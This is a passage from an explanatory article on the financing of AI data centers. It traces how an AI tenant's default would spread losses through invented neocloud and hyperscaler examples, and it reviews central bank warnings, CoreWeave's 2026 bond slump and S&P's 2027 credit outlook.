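Demand for AI could keep growing and still fall short of what these deals assume. Internet traffic was growing when the telecom industry crashed at the turn of the century, as the investment firm PIMCO points out, but companies had built networks for growth that came much later than they expected. AI companies have also made commitments based on expected growth. Anthropic's, for example, assume that its revenue will keep growing quickly for years.

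### How a loss would spread

Suppose Elm, the invented AI company, earns much less than it planned. It uses a data center run by Dogwood, the neocloud. Dogwood bought $7 billion of chips, borrowing $6 billion of the price against the chips themselves. It rents the building from an SPV whose owners put in $1 billion and borrowed another $5 billion. Cedar, the hyperscaler, guarantees up to $3 billion of Dogwood's rent.

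At first, Elm can pay Dogwood from its savings or by selling new shares, so its shareholders absorb the loss. Cutting back on research would save Elm only a limited amount, because it would still owe the full payment under its take-or-pay contract. If some of Elm's shareholders are also its suppliers, as Amazon and Google are for Anthropic, they will have to decide whether to invest more when their own sales to Elm are at risk.

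If Elm stops paying, Dogwood can live on its cash while it looks for another customer, who will probably pay less in a slump. Once the cash is gone, Dogwood defaults on both its loan and its rent. The chip lenders seize and sell the chips, and Dogwood's unsecured bondholders have a claim on whatever else is left. Without rent, the SPV can't pay its own lenders, so it turns to Cedar for the money.

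Suppose all this happens before anyone has repaid any debt. The chips sell for $3 billion and the building for $1.5 billion, and Cedar pays its full $3 billion.

| Who loses | Why | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Dogwood's shareholders | They paid for part of the chips | $1.0 billion |
| Chip lenders | Dogwood owes $6 billion, and the chips fetch $3 billion | $3.0 billion |
| The building's owners | They paid for part of the building | $1.0 billion |
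| Cedar | It pays under the guarantee | $3.0 billion |
| The building's lenders | The SPV owes $5 billion, and they get $3 billion from Cedar and $1.5 billion from the sale | $0.5 billion |
| **Total** | | **$8.5 billion** |

Cedar bears about a third of the loss. Its guarantee saves the building's lenders $3 billion but does not protect the chip lenders, who were relying on Elm's contract.

The effect on Cedar's credit rating depends on how much of the guarantee S&P had already counted as debt. If S&P had added the full $3 billion to Cedar's adjusted debt, the payment would not raise that figure. It would rise only if S&P had counted less or didn't know about the guarantee.

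A slump would also reduce a hyperscaler's own earnings. Fir, the weaker hyperscaler in the ratings example, has a downgrade threshold of 4.5. Suppose its guarantees are capped at $15 billion, of which S&P has counted $10 billion.

| What happens to Fir | Adjusted debt | EBITDA | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | $210 billion | $50 billion | 4.2 |
| It pays all $15 billion and recovers nothing | $215 billion | $50 billion | 4.3 |
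| EBITDA falls 15% | $210 billion | $42.5 billion | 4.9 |
| Both | $215 billion | $42.5 billion | 5.1 |
| Both, and it pays $15 billion more under a guarantee S&P had missed | $230 billion | $42.5 billion | 5.4 |

The fall in earnings does far more damage than the known guarantees, and more than the missed guarantee. This supports Habib's view that disappointing profits are the biggest risk to the hyperscalers' ratings, though the earnings and guarantee problems would probably arrive together.

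Unlike Dogwood, a hyperscaler can stop building and still have a large business. Alphabet's capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 was almost three times the most it could owe on its data center backstops. But hyperscalers have already signed contracts for some of their future spending, and any cuts they make would reduce revenue for chip companies and builders. Nvidia and Broadcom, which have given large guarantees of their own, would then lose sales just as lenders were asking them to pay on those guarantees.

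### Ten guarantees

Suppose a hyperscaler guarantees ten tenants for $5 billion each, and each guarantee has a 10% chance of costing it the full amount. The expected cost is

10 × 10% × $5 billion = $5 billion

however the defaults are connected, as was true of Cedar's guarantees. The chance of paying all ten is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion, if the defaults are independent. It is one in ten if they are perfectly correlated, so that either every tenant defaults or none does.

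Real tenants are somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a slump in AI, and each tenant has a 55% chance of defaulting in a slump and a 5% chance otherwise. The overall chance for each tenant is still 10%, since 0.1 × 55% + 0.9 × 5% = 10%.

| How the defaults are connected | Chance of paying nothing | Chance of paying $25 billion or more | Chance of paying all $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
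| Independent | 35% | 0.16% | 1 in 10 billion |
| Linked by a possible slump | 54% | 7.4% | About 1 in 4,000 |
| Perfectly correlated | 90% | 10% | 1 in 10 |

A partial link between tenants makes a $25 billion bill about 45 times as likely as it would be if they were independent. The link also makes it more likely that the hyperscaler will pay nothing, so a few years without a payout are weak evidence that its guarantees are safe.

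Whether $50 billion would matter depends on which company owes it. If S&P had counted none of these guarantees, paying all ten would raise Hawthorn's leverage from 0.3 to 0.55, still well below its threshold of 1.0, and Fir's from 4.2 to 5.2.

S&P assumed links of this kind when it warned in September about circular deals, saying that one company's default would cause trouble for others. *More Power, Less Cushion* (2026), published in July by another part of S&P Global, gives reasons to expect defaults to come in clusters. It argues that data center operators increasingly depend on the same things, including electricity supply, equipment, permits, capital markets and the pace of AI adoption, so one shock could hurt many of them at once. The argument is sensible, but S&P Global published no estimate of how strong the correlation is, and the article promotes its credit analysis products. Its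 data on current demand were reassuring, as the share of American data center capacity in use rose in 2024 and 2025 even though capacity grew 19% a year.

### Who lent the money

The chain's losses reach four main groups of lenders, and they are exposed in different ways.

Bondholders own most of the hyperscalers' own debt. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, about 8% of all investment-grade corporate bonds issued that year, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). A pension fund that bought a proportional share of every new investment-grade corporate bond would put about 8% of that money into hyperscalers, perhaps without thinking of itself as an investor in AI. These bondholders are among the safest lenders in the chain, while the owners of neoclouds' unsecured bonds are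 among the least safe.

Private credit funds and insurers hold much of the debt of project vehicles. A hyperscaler's guarantee can help this debt qualify as investment grade, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom: on- and off-balance sheet borrowing*, a note in the March 2026 quarterly review of the Bank for International Settlements, an institution owned by central banks. Many insurers can buy little debt below that grade, so a downgrade of the hyperscaler could push some of them to sell. Manzi, Georges and colleagues at S&P Global say that only a few private lenders can handle deals of this size, which concentrates the risk.

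Banks lend to developers and also provide the vehicles with funding lines, which are agreements to lend on request. A vehicle is most likely to draw on its line when it can't borrow elsewhere, so a bank's exposure can grow as the loan becomes riskier. Banks have also lent to some private credit funds. Only part of the nearly $1 trillion of exposure that the Federal Reserve found at the largest American banks would be at risk in an AI slump.

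The BIS note calls the deals "shadow borrowing" because they resemble debt but mostly stay off companies' balance sheets. It names three ways the deals could spread a shock: a vehicle might be unable to refinance, private lenders might lend less in a downturn, or a hyperscaler might have to pay under a guarantee. The first two can begin with the lenders, before any AI company has missed a payment. The note's views are its authors' own and not necessarily those of the BIS.

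### How the central banks' warnings changed

Official concern grew during 2026. In January, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) judged in *Financing the AI boom*, another BIS publication, that the risks to financial stability "appear moderate". They added that the boom could last only if AI companies met high earnings expectations, and that share prices were far higher than debt markets implied.

The Bank of England also became more worried. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2025), published in December, said that if asset prices fell sharply, losses on lending could increase the risks to stability. The Bank was still mostly concerned about what might happen as AI borrowing grew. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, described AI finance as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said that the connections between AI companies and lenders were making stress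 more likely to spread.

The Bank's objection to off-balance-sheet deals is close to Habib's. It said they make it harder to assess whether companies could meet their future liabilities, Morningstar reports. It also described how losses could spread beyond the AI industry. Investors who lose money on AI shares may have to sell other assets, including government bonds, to repay their own borrowing, and those bond sales would raise governments' borrowing costs.

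In one week in November, companies in the Nasdaq Composite share index lost more than $4 trillion of market value, some of which they soon regained. Hedge funds that were reducing their borrowing made the moves larger, but the Bank found that the effects on other markets were limited and that the UK financial system had been resilient. This is good evidence of how the system copes with a fall in share prices, but weaker evidence of how it would cope with a wave of defaults, because no large AI borrower had defaulted.

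### What happened to CoreWeave's bonds

In June 2026, lenders were still relaxed about neoclouds. Applied Digital, a developer, sold $1.59 billion of junk bonds at 7% to pay for a data center that CoreWeave would use (Stan, 2026, *CoreWeave borrowing costs drop from 10% to 7% in six months*). Applied Digital had paid about 10% the previous November. CoreWeave also sold its own bonds in June, at a yield of 9.675% (EconoTimes, 2026, *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny*).

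A global sell-off in AI-related investments began on 7 October. *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* (Phillips and Peck, 2026) reported that a week later CoreWeave's shares fell about 15.5% in a day and its bond yields passed 15%. It found no clear cause, though inflation figures had pushed up interest rates that morning. *CoreWeave’s High-Yield Bond Yield Reaches 15% as Borrowing Costs Rise* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the average junk bond yield that day at 8.41%. Rising rates therefore explain only a little of CoreWeave's trouble. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told staff that markets sometimes misunderstand a new type of company.

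Other companies struggled to sell shares. Burns (2026), in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks*, reports that Firmus, an Australian neocloud, abandoned its public offering within three days, and that shares in South Korea's Elice fell more than 32% on their first day of trading. Microsoft's cancellation of a British data center deal also cast doubt on Nscale's plans to go public. On 20 October, the day after Habib spoke, CoreWeave's bonds reached new lows:

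| CoreWeave debt, 20–22 October 2026 | Price per $100 owed |
|---|---|
| Unsecured bond due 2031, paying 9.75% | About $79.25 |
| Unsecured six-year bond, paying 9.625% | $77.50 |
| Secured $2.6 billion loan due 2031 | $97.75 to $98.75 |
| Investment-grade secured loan due 2032 | $98.50 to $99.50 |

Someone who bought the first bond at $79.25 would receive $9.75 of interest a year and gain $20.75 in 2031 if CoreWeave repaid it in full. Together these give a yield of about 16%. CoreWeave still pays 9.75%, so a falling price hurts it only when it needs to borrow again.

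The secured loans hardly fell in price, since lenders could take chips and customer contracts if CoreWeave failed. *CoreWeave's Debt Stress Tests Private Credit's AI Financing Boom* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Slashdot, called the episode one of the clearest market tests of private credit's role in AI. The test is indirect, though, because the debt that fell most was a public bond. Private loans rarely trade, so their prices can look steady while their risk rises.

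The fall continued in November. By the 6th, insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost about eight times as much as insuring Nvidia's, according to *What CoreWeave's 16% bond yield says about AI debt* (Owen, 2026), which summarizes a CNBC report. Insurance had become more expensive even for the strongest AI companies, though from low levels. *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave's 9% bond due 2031 fell to 76.6 cents on the dollar on 24 November, its lowest price yet, and yielded 18% the next day.

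Ehsan also reported that default insurance implied a more than 70% chance that CoreWeave would default within five years. That figure needs some care. A common way to estimate the yearly chance of default is

yearly chance ≈ yearly cost of insurance ÷ share of the debt that lenders would lose

One measure put the yearly cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt against default at 13.14% of the amount insured. If lenders lose 60% of their money in a default, that cost implies a yearly chance of default of about 22%, or roughly 70% over five years. If they lose 80%, the five-year chance is about 59%. Sellers of this insurance also charge extra for taking on risk, so the true chance is probably lower than these estimates.

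CoreWeave came under pressure from lenders even though its results showed no sign that demand had collapsed. *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) reports that third-quarter revenue rose 168% to $3.66 billion. Customers were still signing contracts, and contracted future revenue rose from $104 billion to $132.5 billion in three months. But CoreWeave had $46.9 billion of debt, and its interest bill of $846 million was four times its operating income. Investors worried that it would have to refinance at very high rates.

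CoreWeave responded by relying more on its customers for funding. It said it would issue no more unsecured debt at the parent company through 2027 at current yields, and it expected about $9 billion of prepayments and deposits within three months. Prepayments are another way for a large company to support a weaker one without guaranteeing anything. If a neocloud fails before it delivers the computing power, a customer that has paid in advance may have to seek repayment alongside the other creditors. CoreWeave also arranged to sell up to 35 million new shares, but at late November's price of about $43 these would raise only $1.5 billion, against planned capital spending of at least $37 billion in 2026.

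In late November, banks were preparing a loan of $4.5 billion to $5 billion to buy chips that CoreWeave would run for Meta. They expected an investment-grade rating and an interest rate of 7% to 7.5%, while CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yielded 18%. The chips and Meta's contract account for most of that gap. Meta would not owe the debt, but its payments would be the main source of repayment.

CoreWeave had borrowed on similar terms in March at about 5.9%, two percentage points above the US government's rate. Government bond yields had since risen by more than a point, which could explain most of the increase in CoreWeave's rate. Lenders seem to have lost much more confidence in CoreWeave than in the companies that buy from it. If they also came to doubt Meta, the cheap loans would no longer be available.

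### S&P's outlook for 2027

In its outlook for 2027, which EconoTimes reported on 4 December, S&P expects investors to buy enough bonds to finance AI projects and does not predict a credit crunch. It expects global bond issuance to grow only 2.7% after a strong 2026, and yields to fall gradually as inflation eases. Weak borrowers might not benefit, because the extra interest they pay compared with safe borrowers is unusually low and could rise.

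S&P Global has also raised its spending figures for the six hyperscalers since September, to more than $1.4 trillion in 2027 and more than $8 trillion between 2025 and 2030. If lenders become choosier while the companies need more money, neoclouds will have a stronger reason to ask hyperscalers for guarantees. The obligations Habib described could therefore grow even if demand for AI holds up.

The outlook lists falling token prices as a risk. AI companies usually charge by the token, a small unit of text. If the price of a token halves, customers have to use twice as many to keep revenue the same, and revenue has to grow a great deal to pay for the data centers. Moody's separately expects credit quality to worsen unevenly in 2027, with heavily indebted borrowers suffering most.

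### The case for calm

The strongest hyperscalers could survive a bad slump. Manzi and colleagues, writing when the Hyperion deal was new, did not expect slow adoption of AI to significantly affect Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon or Meta, because these companies earn money from several businesses. They did not include Oracle in this group. They thought companies that had invested heavily without making a profit and relied on outside funding were the most vulnerable.

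They also noted that developers had usually found tenants before building. After the dot-com crash, by contrast, 50% to 70% of data center space stood empty in places such as Northern Virginia and Dallas. A signed lease offers protection only if the tenant can pay. Large data centers in remote places are also hard to use for anything else.

In 2026, PIMCO similarly found that the high-quality hyperscalers were much stronger than telecom companies had been at the same stage of their boom, and that they were putting a smaller share of their operating cash flow into capital spending. That comparison depends on cash flow continuing to grow, and estimates of capital spending have risen since PIMCO wrote. PIMCO also warned that circular financing can support demand for a while but cannot replace customers who are willing to pay.

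Habib said S&P saw no major disconnect between market prices and its ratings, a judgment based on a longer view than bond traders take. Investors who think CoreWeave is in danger and S&P, which considers Alphabet safe, could both be right. S&P's view depends on the hyperscalers' revenue accelerating from 2028, and on their having promised little that S&P doesn't know about. Unknown commitments would matter much more for Oracle, which has almost no room below its downgrade threshold, than for Alphabet or Microsoft.
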